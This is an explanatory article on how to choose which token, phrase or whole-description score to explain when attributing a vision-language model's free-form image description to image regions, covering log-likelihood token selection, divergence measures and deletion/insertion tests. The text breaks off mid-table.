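# Choosing what to attribute in free-form image descriptions

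## What must be settled before a description can be traced to its image?

A multimodal assistant is a language model that takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Attribution scores each region of the image, or each earlier word, by how much it contributed to a chosen part of that answer. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The practice developed around image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. An assistant that describes a picture writes many words, but a heatmap can explain only one number at a time, so someone must first choose which number to explain.

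In an invented example, a user uploads a photograph and asks for a description, and the model replies, "A brown dog lies on a red sofa. The dog has a blue collar." (Any numbers attached to this example, here or later, are illustrative.) What made the model say this depends on which part of the description we mean. If we mean the word "blue", the answer is presumably a narrow strip of pixels around the dog's neck. If we mean the second "dog", much of the answer lies in the text, because the first sentence already mentions a dog and a sentence that opens with "The" will quite likely mention it again. For the whole description, the answer includes the dog, sofa and collar. Someone asking why the model wrote "blue" rather than "red" needs yet another answer.

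### How the assistant writes

The language model inside the assistant reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. It represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, so the picture must also be converted to vectors. A vision encoder (a separate network for images) cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A smaller network then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses, producing the image tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors, then averages neighbouring vectors to get a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 image tokens. Each token stands for a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a heatmap with one value per token can be no finer than that.

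From here on, the image tokens behave much like text. In Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of models from Alibaba, they join the word vectors in the language model's input, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the newer Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token, but it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder inside the first three layers of the language model. Blanking the image tokens at the input would leave those later additions in place, whereas changing the picture alters both. Tokens also correspond less closely to their patches than the grid suggests. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, stress that the model mixes information between image tokens, so the vector at the collar's position may carry something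 about the sofa.

The assistant then writes the description one token at a time, a process called autoregressive generation. At each step, it uses the image tokens, the prompt and the text it has already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, then appends it to the input for the next step. When the example reaches "blue", the input contains the image tokens, the prompt and the words "A brown dog lies on a red sofa. The dog has a".

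Attention lets one position in this sequence draw information from others. In most of these models it is causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and on what precedes it. The image comes first, so the words can draw on it, but the vectors at the image positions stay the same whatever the assistant goes on to write, as Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues explain in *DEX-AR* (2026). They also tested two models that handle their input differently. In PaliGemma, image and prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions, and in Florence-2, the text draws on the image through a separate cross-attention mechanism. Both still write their answers from left to right.

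### The score a classifier has and a description lacks

A classifier's design settles what to explain. It has one output per label, so anyone who wants to know why it returned "dog" explains the "dog" output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a method that much later work adapts, showed how much the map of relevant image regions depends on the output one picks. In one example, a question-answering model that chose from a fixed list of answers was shown a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what colour the hydrant was. With the same model, photograph and question, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

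A free-form answer has no single prediction score. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason older heatmap methods do not carry over directly. But the model does produce scores at every step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that each generation step is a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. The example is therefore sixteen classifications in a row, if every word and full stop counts as one token. The target score, the single number that an attribution explains, must somehow be computed from the scores from these steps.

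Each step offers three versions of the number. The logit is the raw score that the model gives to a token, and it can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y_t = w \mid I, q, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the text before position $t$, and $z_w$ the logit of token $w$. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. Suppose that only three words could follow "The dog has a", with logits of 1.95 for "blue", 0.69 for "red" and 0 for "green". Their probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the log-probability of "blue" is −0.36.

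A word's logit and its probability can move in opposite directions. If a change to the picture raises the logit of "blue" to 2.5 and that of "red" to 4, the probability of "blue" drops to 0.18. Published methods differ on which score they use. Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw score for classes but the log-probability for captions, while Liang and colleagues define the score of a written token as its log-probability given the image and the preceding text.

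Log-probabilities have one great convenience, which is that they add. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, so in logarithms:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid I, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

If "collar" has probability 0.8 after "blue", the phrase "blue collar" has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and its log-probability is −0.36 − 0.22 = −0.58. Adding the log-probabilities of all sixteen tokens in the same way gives one number for the whole description.

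### Unit, comparison and earlier text

The first decision is whether to attribute a token, a phrase or the entire text. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a method that produces an attribution map for any set of output tokens the user selects, from a single word to the full sentence. Some tokens may not need a map, since words like "on" and "a" may depend little on the image.

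The log-probability of "blue" rises whenever the picture makes "blue" more likely, no matter which other words become less likely. To explain why the model chose "blue" and not "red", one makes "red" the foil and explains the difference between the two scores. This is possible because the model scores its entire vocabulary at each step, including words it never writes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, for example, drew a map for "white" on a photograph whose caption mentioned only a horse and carriage on a city street. Where a model had wrongly answered "Yes" to a question about a picture, Chen and colleagues explained the score of "No" to find the regions that would have supported the right answer. A clean-looking map for a word is therefore no evidence that the model wrote the word or came close to writing it.

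The treatment of earlier text is harder to notice and probably causes more confusion. Most attribution tests change the picture, then either keep the original words and compute how probable each one now is (fixed-text scoring, also called teacher forcing) or let the model write new text (regeneration). A case from Xing and colleagues illustrates both. Asked who made a painting, the model LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci. When it regenerated its answer from a fully blurred version, it named Vincent van Gogh. Fixed-text scoring keeps the Leonardo sentence and measures how much the blur lowers the probability of each of its tokens.

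The two tests can give opposite results for the same word. If a grey rectangle covers the dog in the example and the text stays fixed, the probability of the first "dog" falls from, say, 0.8 to 0.1, but that of the second hardly changes, because "A brown dog" still precedes it. If the model instead writes the description again, it may produce "A red sofa stands by a window", and the second "dog" disappears too. Keeping the text fixed isolates the direct effect of the image on a word, while regenerating it also includes the indirect effect through earlier words. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) examines this indirect effect experimentally.

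Regeneration also has a practical drawback, because the new answer may not contain the word "blue", leaving nothing to score. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole answers. The method hides objects singly and in combinations, collects a new answer each time, converts the old and new answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the vectors are. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be used on commercial systems such as GPT-4o. But the similarity score covers the whole answer, so it cannot show separately how hiding an object affects "blue" and "sofa".

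Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared both kinds of target on two text-only tasks, summarising articles and answering questions about a passage. One target was the average log-probability of the original output with its words fixed, and the others measured how closely a regenerated output resembled the original. Some of the similarity measures produced attributions very close to those from log-probabilities, though the agreement varied with the model and the task. This is mildly reassuring for whole outputs, but it is not evidence about single words deep in a long description, where the grey rectangle causes problems.

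A few questions about the example, with the choices that each implies:

| Question | Unit | Comparison | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the picture supports "blue"? | token | none | fixed |
| Which part supports "a red sofa"? | phrase | none | fixed |
| Why "blue" and not "red"? | token | foil: "red" | fixed |
| Which objects shape the description at all? | whole text | none | regenerated |

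### From a number to a heatmap, and a test of the heatmap

Given a target score, there are three main ways to spread it over the picture.

Activation methods compute the map from the model's internal state. Liang and colleagues start from a variant that applies the model's output layer to the vector at each image position and takes the logit of the target word. Attention maps use the attention weights from the current position to each image token. These weights depend on the position but not on the target word, so the map at "blue" would be the same if the model had written "red" there.

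Gradient methods measure how fast the target score changes as some internal quantity changes. Grad-CAM takes the derivatives of the score with respect to the vision network's feature maps, averages them into one weight per feature map, and adds up the weighted maps, keeping only the positive part.

Perturbation methods change the image and score the output again. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score its copy received. To explain a word in a caption, they held the earlier words fixed.

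These methods often produce different maps for the same target, so one needs a way to choose between them without relying on which looks right. Petsiuk and colleagues argue against comparing a map with a human-drawn box around the object. If a model recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map should highlight the road, but under that comparison this would be scored as an error. They proposed two tests instead. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the picture in order of attribution, highest first, records the target score after each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A low area is better, because a good map makes the target score fall early. For the insertion score, one starts from an uninformative image and restores the real pixels in the same order. Here a high area is better, because the target score should rise early. If the map for "blue"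 is right, greying out the collar should lower the word's score almost at once, and restoring the collar alone should bring most of it back.

The uninformative image, or baseline, should contain as little information as possible about the answer while still resembling a photograph. If an oval patch is restored on a plain grey canvas, a classifier may report a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore began insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the picture. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Xing and colleagues later compared baselines for LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of visual questions. Blur gave the best insertion scores on all three (on one set, 0.811 against 0.696 for random noise and 0.644 for a blank image). The deletion scores for blur and noise were much closer, and noise did slightly better on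 one set.

For a description, the curve has to track the chosen target, normally with the written words held fixed. Bousselham and colleagues track perplexity, which rises as the fixed text becomes less probable under the model, so a larger area under their deletion curve is better. The choice of tokens also changes the scores considerably. When Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5's captions, its deletion score was 0.455 over all the tokens of a caption, and 0.281 over only those tokens whose scores shifted clearly when a mask hid the entire image.

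## What does a heatmap for one token show, and which tokens need one?

The simplest target score is the log-probability of a single token. For "blue" in the example it is

$$\log P(\text{blue} \mid I, q, \text{A brown dog lies on a red sofa. The dog has a})$$

and a heatmap shows which parts of the photograph raise or lower this number. The earlier words are part of the condition and do not change. So the map can locate the evidence for "blue" at a point where the model is already describing something that the dog has. Why the model went on about the dog instead of the room is a different matter, and a map for "blue" has no bearing on it.

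The map also usually hides how much the picture mattered. DEX-AR (Bousselham et al.), for example, rescales every token's map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A token whose probability barely responds to the photograph then gets a map as vivid as the one for "blue", and its bright patches may be little more than noise. To interpret a single-token map sensibly, one also needs to know how much the token's probability changes when the picture is removed.

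Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, computed that number for text used to train LLaVA-1.5. They scored each token with its image and again with a blurred copy, then subtracted the second log-probability from the first. The difference was 6.08 for "black", so the real image made the word about 440 times as probable as the blurred one did. It was 5.99 for "lying" and 3.59 for "white", but only 0.03 for "a", 0.01 for "of" and 0.00 for the word ending "ize". The words came from the dataset's own answers, and the model had not finished training, so the exact values may not carry over to descriptions that a finished assistant writes. After rescaling, though, differences of 6 and 0.01 would produce equally colourful heatmaps.

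### Word pieces, grammar and the opening token

The da Vinci case shows several of these effects in one sentence. LLaVA-1.5 generated "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci" when asked whether it knew who had painted the picture. Xing and colleagues kept this text fixed and compared each token's probability under the original picture and the fully blurred one.

The probabilities of most tokens hardly changed. Some of these tokens are predictable from grammar. For example, "by" is likely to follow "the painting was created" whatever the picture contains. The probability of "painting" also changed little, even though it looks like a visual word, presumably because the question had already mentioned painting.

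More surprisingly, the model writes the painter's name in pieces, and "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" all kept roughly the same probability when the image was blurred. "Leon" is already in the text by then, and a painter whose name starts that way is almost certainly Leonardo da Vinci, so the evidence from the picture bears on "Leon". A person who wants to know what in the painting suggested da Vinci might well click on "Vinci", but a map for "inci" has almost nothing to explain, and the useful map is the one for "Leon". This depends partly on the vocabulary, since a model that stored the full name as one token would have all the evidence at that token.

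The opening token has the opposite problem. "Yes" names nothing in the picture, but its probability fell a good deal when the image was blurred. When the model wrote its own answer from the blurred image, it began "The image is a painting by", so part of the drop reflects a switch to a different kind of sentence. Some of the drop could also reflect visual evidence, because answering "Yes" amounts to claiming to recognise the painting. We can't tell the two apart from the probability alone. In the dog example, the model could have opened with "The", "This" or "In" instead of "A", so a heatmap for "A" would mix any effect the picture has on phrasing with the evidence for a dog.

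### Selecting tokens with a log-likelihood ratio

Xing and colleagues wanted a heatmap for a whole answer that these tokens would not distort. Their solution is to find the tokens that depend on the image and explain only those. Let $\tilde I$ be the uninformative image, in their case the blurred copy. Because log-probabilities add, the change in the log-probability of the whole answer splits into one term per token:

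$$\log P(y \mid I, q) - \log P(y \mid \tilde I, q) = \sum_{t} \underbrace{\left[\log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{LLR}_t}$$

Each term is the log-likelihood ratio of one token, the same quantity that Lee and Hwang later measured. Calculating it takes little computation. The answer already exists, so one run of the model over the blurred image, the question and the full answer gives all the probabilities.

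A token then enters the selected set $K$ if its ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ and it is not the first token of the answer:

$$K = \{\, t : \text{LLR}_t > \alpha,\ t \neq 1 \,\}, \qquad f = \sum_{t \in K} \log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

The target score $f$ is the summed log-probability of the selected tokens. The ratio decides which tokens count and then drops out. Here is how this might go for five tokens of the dog description:

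| Token | Probability with the photograph | Probability with the blurred copy | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening "A" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| first "dog" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| second "dog" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| "blue" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| "collar" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

With a threshold of 1, the first "dog" and "blue" are selected, and $f$ is −0.22 − 0.36 = −0.58. The opening "A" passes the threshold but is excluded because of its position. A threshold of 0.1 would also select "collar". Xing and colleagues do not report the $\alpha$ they used, although the heatmap depends on it.

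Excluding the first token is a sensible fix for one-sentence answers. But a description has many sentences, and the rule treats the opening tokens of later sentences like any others, even though they may determine what follows. After "A brown dog lies on a red sofa.", the choice between "The" and "Behind" decides whether the next words are about the dog or the background.

To turn $f$ into a heatmap, Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++, which searches for a mask that selects part of the picture. Blurring the selected area should lower $f$ as much as possible, and restoring only that area in a blurred picture should raise $f$ as much as possible. Penalty terms keep the area small and its edges smooth. The original method used a separate mask for each goal. Xing and colleagues optimised a single mask for both, which cut the average time per example from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but made five of six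 test scores slightly worse.

To measure how much the token selection itself contributes, they compared it on LLaVA-1.5 with two alternatives, using the probability of the entire answer and letting a standard keyword extractor pick the words. The questions came from MMVP, which is built from images that a common vision encoder has trouble telling apart; MMStar, whose questions models mostly can't answer without the image; and CV-Bench. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

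| Tokens in the target | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| selected by log-likelihood ratio | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| entire answer | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.409 / 0.967 |
| extracted keywords | 0.367 / 0.809 | 0.302 / 0.931 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

The selection does best overall, but only slightly. On MMVP the keyword extractor, which never sees the image, does almost as well, and using the entire answer does slightly better in two of the six columns. It is also unclear whether the curves in all three rows track the same tokens, and if each row tracks its own target, small gaps between rows mean very little.

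The mask search beats other heatmap methods by larger margins. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM scored 0.679 for deletion and 0.441 for insertion, against 0.366 and 0.811 for the mask search. A gradient method called IIA was the best competitor on that model and came close, with 0.401 and 0.805, but it fell far behind on the newer LLaVA-OneVision (0.576 and 0.551, against 0.305 and 0.778). Part of the mask search's advantage arises because it optimises almost exactly what the deletion and insertion tests measure, which Grad-CAM does not do.

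### How often the blurred image makes little difference

Xing and colleagues also used the ratio to measure how much whole answers depend on the image. When they blurred the image, LLaVA-1.5's answer lost less than 30% of its probability on 25.3% of the MMVP questions, and between 30% and 70% on another 16.3%. The share of answers that lost less than 30% was 16.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and 3.3% for Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders. LLaVA-1.5 looked much more dependent on the image on MMStar, where only 7.5% of its answers lost less than 30%.

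These percentages are for entire answers, and token probabilities multiply. If each token in a ten-token answer loses a tenth of its probability, the answer loses 65%, although no single token has changed much. A change in only the preferred opening word has a similar effect. A large loss is therefore weak evidence that the answer contains strongly visual words. A small loss is more informative, and for LLaVA-1.5 it occurred in a quarter of cases on a dataset designed to test vision.

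A heatmap can show little for such answers. Xing and colleagues note that their search may fail when the original and blurred images give similar scores, because there is no difference for a mask to explain. They therefore kept only the questions on which all the models showed a clear difference, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. The comparisons between heatmap methods above use this filtered set, plus a fourth collection of open-ended questions, so they show how the methods perform when blurring the image clearly changes the score.

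DEX-AR, the gradient method, can filter tokens without the second image. Bousselham and colleagues measure how sensitive a token's score is to the model's attention to image tokens and to text tokens. They take the largest gradient of each kind, subtract the text value from the image value, and set negative results to zero. A token that responds more strongly to text than to the image therefore adds nothing to the map for the full answer. On a set of questions with labels for visual and filler words, this filter and a similar one inside the model together raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. Bousselham and colleagues count "wearing" in "The young woman is wearing a floral dress" as a grammatical word. That verb may well follow from its context, but Lee and Hwang found some of their highest values for verbs such as "flying" and "standing", so a list of word types can't replace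 measuring the tokens.

### When two images are not enough

Chen and colleagues object to comparing a full image with an empty one. As parts of the image appear one after another, a token's probability can rise and then fall, so it may end close to where it started even though the image affected it strongly in between. If a token is unrelated to the image, its probability should stay flat throughout.

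Suppose the dog's collar is blue but has a large red tag. Without the image, "blue" has a probability of 0.2. Revealing the dog raises it to 0.3, and revealing the collar raises it to 0.8. Revealing the tag shifts some of the probability to "red", which lowers "blue" to 0.6, and revealing the red sofa lowers it to 0.25. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore ln(0.25/0.2) ≈ 0.22, low enough for many thresholds to exclude the word.

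Their influence score uses the entire path. EAGLE first ranks the regions of the picture by a search that looks for those that best support the chosen tokens. Let $p_r$ be the probability of the written token when the first $r$ of $n$ regions are visible and the earlier text is fixed. The score adds up how far each of these values lies above the lowest one:

$$E_t = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \left( p_r - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p_j \right)$$

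For "blue", the values 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.25 give 0.05 + 0.55 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.95, while a flat path would give zero. The score differs from the log-likelihood ratio in two further ways. First, it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, so it gives little weight to a rare word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, even though that is a fiftyfold increase. Second, it can never be negative, because it counts changes in probability in either direction. A word that the picture makes less likely therefore gets a positive influence score but a negative ratio.

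The formula above is from the main text of the paper, but the algorithm in its supplement measures how far each value lies below the *highest* one. Both versions give zero for a flat path, but they can rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, a word with the path 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 needs only two regions, and a word with the path 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 needs all four. The main text's formula gives them scores of 2.4 and 0.8, and the supplement's formula swaps those scores. Anyone who compares influence scores between words needs to know which version produced them.

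The influence score also depends on the path. A probability may fluctuate simply because half-revealed pictures are rare in the model's training data. Since the score counts every fluctuation above the minimum, a small positive value is not good evidence of dependence. The influence score also takes more computation than the log-likelihood ratio, because it needs the entire region search first, while the ratio needs one extra run of the model.

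Chen and colleagues still use the two-point comparison to choose "sensitive tokens" for testing their maps. These are tokens whose score changes by more than 0.2 when a mask covers the entire image. (They call this score a logit, but their tests average probabilities, so 0.2 is most likely a change in probability.) They criticise this comparison themselves, and in the example with the red tag it would leave out "blue". The inconsistency is less serious because they use the comparison only to evaluate maps, not to produce them. But in their captioning tests, EAGLE's lead over other methods in insertion and deletion scores is larger on the tokens selected this way than on whole captions.

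The 0.2 rule and Xing and colleagues' rule can also disagree. A drop from 0.95 to 0.70 passes the 0.2 rule, though its log-likelihood ratio is only 0.31. A drop from 0.05 to 0.005 fails the 0.2 rule, though its ratio is 2.30. An unusual but informative word, such as the name of a rare dog breed, could easily show the second pattern.

### Counting the tokens that depend on the image

Most of the large counts come from reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for correct answers and adjust it to make such answers more likely. The reward normally applies equally to every token of a long answer. Several groups wanted to concentrate it on the tokens that depend on the picture, so they had to identify those tokens.

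Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure that looks beyond the written token. At each step they compared the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary under the real image and under a copy with about half the patches blacked out:

$$D_t = \sum_{w} P(w \mid I, q, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P(w \mid I, q, y_{<t})}{P(w \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t})}$$

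This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log-likelihood ratio averaged over all the words the model could have written, with each word weighted by its probability under the real image. Suppose "blue", "red" and "green" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the real image, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with the altered copy. The divergence is then 0.58. If the model samples "red", the log-likelihood ratio for that word is −0.92, so Xing and colleagues' rule would discard it. The divergence is still 0.58, which correctly reflects the image's strong effect on that step.

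When Qwen2.5-VL solved mathematical problems that relied on diagrams, most tokens had very low divergence and a few had high divergence. The high-divergence tokens were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. In one worked solution, the top 40% also included "Since" and "Therefore", which don't name anything in a diagram. Like the opening "Yes", they may be positions where the picture affects which kind of sentence comes next.

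Huang and colleagues then trained models with different measures and compared their average accuracy on eight sets of reasoning problems. The divergence gave 57.5%. The drop in the probability of the written token, which is close to the 0.2 rule, gave 50.3%, worse than the 55.0% from ordinary training with no visual measure. A measure that is poor for training can still be suitable for choosing which words to map, but this result is a reason not to treat the written token's probability as a summary of everything the image did at that step. The kind of altered image mattered less, with noise, blur and a plain grey canvas all giving between 56.4% and 56.5%.

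In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) compared predictions with and without the image for 1,050,423 tokens of reasoning about geometry problems, keeping the preceding text fixed. They found that 33,180 tokens (3.2%) accounted for 74.1% of the total divergence. To check whether these tokens were related to the diagram's content, they replaced the image with facts about the diagram in text, such as a marked length, then changed those facts, for instance by adding 1 to a number. The predictions shifted more at the selected tokens than elsewhere.

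The 3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many words in a description need a heatmap. A geometry solution takes a few values from the diagram and then calculates for many lines, whereas a description keeps referring to the picture. A few very large values can also dominate a total even when many other tokens depend on the image to a useful degree. Huang and colleagues leave about half the patches visible, while *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) masks 60% of them, so a large object may remain recognisable in both studies. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether their approach suits detailed captioning.

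Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, found the same long-tailed pattern in mathematical answers, then measured the divergence on captions with known errors. Words for things that were in the picture had a higher average divergence than words for things the model had made up. This makes sense, since an invented object must come largely from the model's expectations about language. But if a description mentions a cat that is not there, a rule that keeps only image-dependent tokens is more likely to discard "cat", the word that most needs checking. Perhaps a low divergence for a concrete noun should be a reason to look at it more closely.

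Selecting tokens by the model's uncertainty requires no second image, but it picks out different tokens than comparing two images does. As Huang and colleagues point out, a model that reads "25" off a diagram may predict it with almost no uncertainty, even though it could not predict it without the diagram. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar difference. It ranks tokens by how closely their internal vectors resemble those of the image tokens. Removing the image shifted the vectors of the high-ranking tokens more than those of the most uncertain tokens, which were often words that introduce a correction or a check.

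Averages over all tokens can mislead in the same way as a rescaled heatmap. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, estimated how much each part of the input contributed to each output token in four models. Text contributed more than the image in every task, though the image's share was larger when the models explained an answer than when they gave it. Before combining the tokens, they scaled each token's contributions to the same total. In a longer answer, "of" and "ardo" then count as much as "blue", so some of the text's larger share may reflect how many such tokens there are.

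### Late words whose evidence is already in the text

All of these measures keep the earlier text in place, so the blur hardly affects the second "dog" in the table. Its log-likelihood ratio is 0.06 and its change in probability is 0.05, so Xing and colleagues' rule and the 0.2 rule both discard it. The influence score does not select it either. It reveals the picture region by region, but the first "dog" is in the text at every step, so the path is almost flat.

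This loss is harmless if the aim is one map for the whole description, because the first "dog" is still in the target and the map includes its evidence. Likewise, "Leon" can stand in for "inci". The loss matters when someone asks about the later word itself. Suppose the model had ended its description with "so it is probably someone's pet". Every rule above would probably class "pet" as coming from language alone, because it follows naturally from "collar" and "sofa" earlier in the description. Yet the model mentioned a collar and a sofa because they were in the photograph, and it would presumably not have written "pet" for a photograph of a wolf in the snow.

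The photograph affects "pet" indirectly, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) counts indirect contributions as well as direct ones. If a test that holds the text fixed finds no dependence on the picture, that means the picture adds little *beyond what the text already contains*, but the word may still have a basis in the picture.

The problem probably gets worse in longer answers. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image is highest in the first steps of a long answer, then drops quickly as the model relies more on what it has already written. Removing the image tokens partway through confirmed that the models did not need them for the whole answer. A single threshold for all positions will therefore tend to keep early words and reject late ones, even if they describe the same object. Choosing the top few per cent of words in each answer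 does not fix this, because the early words still rank highest.

Filtering by sentence instead of by token reduces the effect. *ScaleCap* (2025), a method for removing invented details from captions, computes the difference in probability with and without the image for every token, but keeps or drops whole sentences so the text stays fluent. Such a filter would keep the second "dog" if "blue", which is in the same sentence, depends enough on the image. It might still drop a closing sentence like the one about the pet, in which every word follows from earlier text.

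## How can a phrase or a whole description be explained as one unit?

Someone who checks a description usually has a claim in mind, such as "there is a red sofa", and the model spreads that claim over several tokens. Because log-probabilities add, the obvious target score for a phrase is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose that "red" has a probability of 0.6 after "A brown dog lies on a", and that "sofa" has a probability of 0.5 after "red". Covering the sofa with a grey rectangle lowers these to 0.1 and 0.4:

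| | With the photograph | With the sofa hidden | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| "sofa", given "red" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| "red sofa" | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.01 |

When the rectangle hides the sofa, the phrase "red sofa" becomes 7.5 times less probable, and "red" gets 89% of the credit. "Red" gets more than "sofa" because it comes first. Fixed-text scoring keeps "red" in place when it scores "sofa", and a dog lying on something red is fairly likely to be on a sofa. The split doesn't show that the picture supports the colour better than the furniture, since the rectangle hides the evidence for both. In Spanish the phrase would be "sofá rojo", and the noun would probably get most of the credit. The total for a phrase is therefore easier to interpret than its division among the words.

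One shortcut is to explain only the token with the largest log-ratio. This works well for "Leon" in the da Vinci answer, where the rest of the name follows almost automatically. For "red sofa" it would discard only 11% of the change, but a map for "red" need not include the armrest, which may be what distinguishes a sofa from a red blanket. Some methods can explain only one token at a time. Chen and colleagues point out this limitation in TAM, which builds its maps from the model's internal activations.

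### Adding logarithms or adding probabilities

Xing and colleagues add up log-probabilities, while Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities themselves. The two sums can disagree about which tokens matter. Take one token whose probability halves when a region disappears, and another that was improbable to begin with:

| Change in the token's probability | Fall in the summed probabilities | Fall in the summed logs |
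|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.61 |

Summing probabilities gives the first token about 45 times as much weight as the second, while summing logs gives the second almost seven times as much weight as the first. The extra weight from logs is appropriate if the second token names a rare breed of dog, because the region made that name a hundred times more probable. But if the token is an odd wording that the model happened to draw at random, a map of the whole caption may explain little besides that wording.

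The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the log-probability of the exact text. The sum of their probabilities is the average number of positions at which the model would draw the original token if it drew one token at each position, always with the original text before it. A token with a very low probability therefore adds almost nothing to this second sum.

Averaging the token log-probabilities instead of summing them changes the scale of a map but not its pattern, so the choice matters only when one compares texts of different lengths. The average log-probability that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used reduces to the ordinary classifier score when the output is a single token. *Tracing the Evidence* takes the exponential of that average, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "red sofa" it falls from √0.30 ≈ 0.55 to √0.04 = 0.20. The geometric mean always lies between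 0 and 1. It ranks altered images in the same order as the summed log-probabilities do, but it gives different areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

*Tracing the Evidence* applies this score to complete responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, including the reasoning before the answer. On MMStar, its method reached an insertion score of 0.600 and a deletion score of 0.352 when only image patches changed. The best of seven other methods reached 0.563 and 0.384. The choice of method therefore makes a measurable but modest difference, even when a long response is treated as one unit.

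### When the token maps add up to the phrase map

If a map comes from plain gradients, the map for "red sofa" is exactly the sum of the maps for "red" and "sofa", because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

$$\nabla\left[\log P(\text{red}) + \log P(\text{sofa} \mid \text{red})\right] = \nabla \log P(\text{red}) + \nabla \log P(\text{sofa} \mid \text{red})$$

Shapley values are also additive, so the values for a summed score equal the sum of the values for its parts. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the target score when that region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues relied on additivity when they compared their method with one that produces a separate map for each output token. They summed that method's maps, which is equivalent to explaining the summed log-probability. RISE's average of random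 masks is also additive if every token uses the same masks. With such methods, one can compute the token maps once and group them into phrases afterwards.

Many popular maps lose this property because they discard negative values. Suppose a blue cushion lies on the red sofa, and its patch gets −2 for "red" and +3 for "sofa". Explaining the phrase gives the patch a value of 1. If the method sets each token's negative values to zero before adding, the patch gets 3, which makes the cushion look like much better evidence for a red sofa than it is. Grad-CAM has this problem because it keeps only the positive part. DEX-AR also breaks the equality because it rescales each token's map.

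Methods that search for the best regions don't add up either. Imagine that there is room for only one region, and that these are the probabilities when that region alone is visible:

| Visible region | "red" | "sofa" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| back cushion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| armrest | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| seat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

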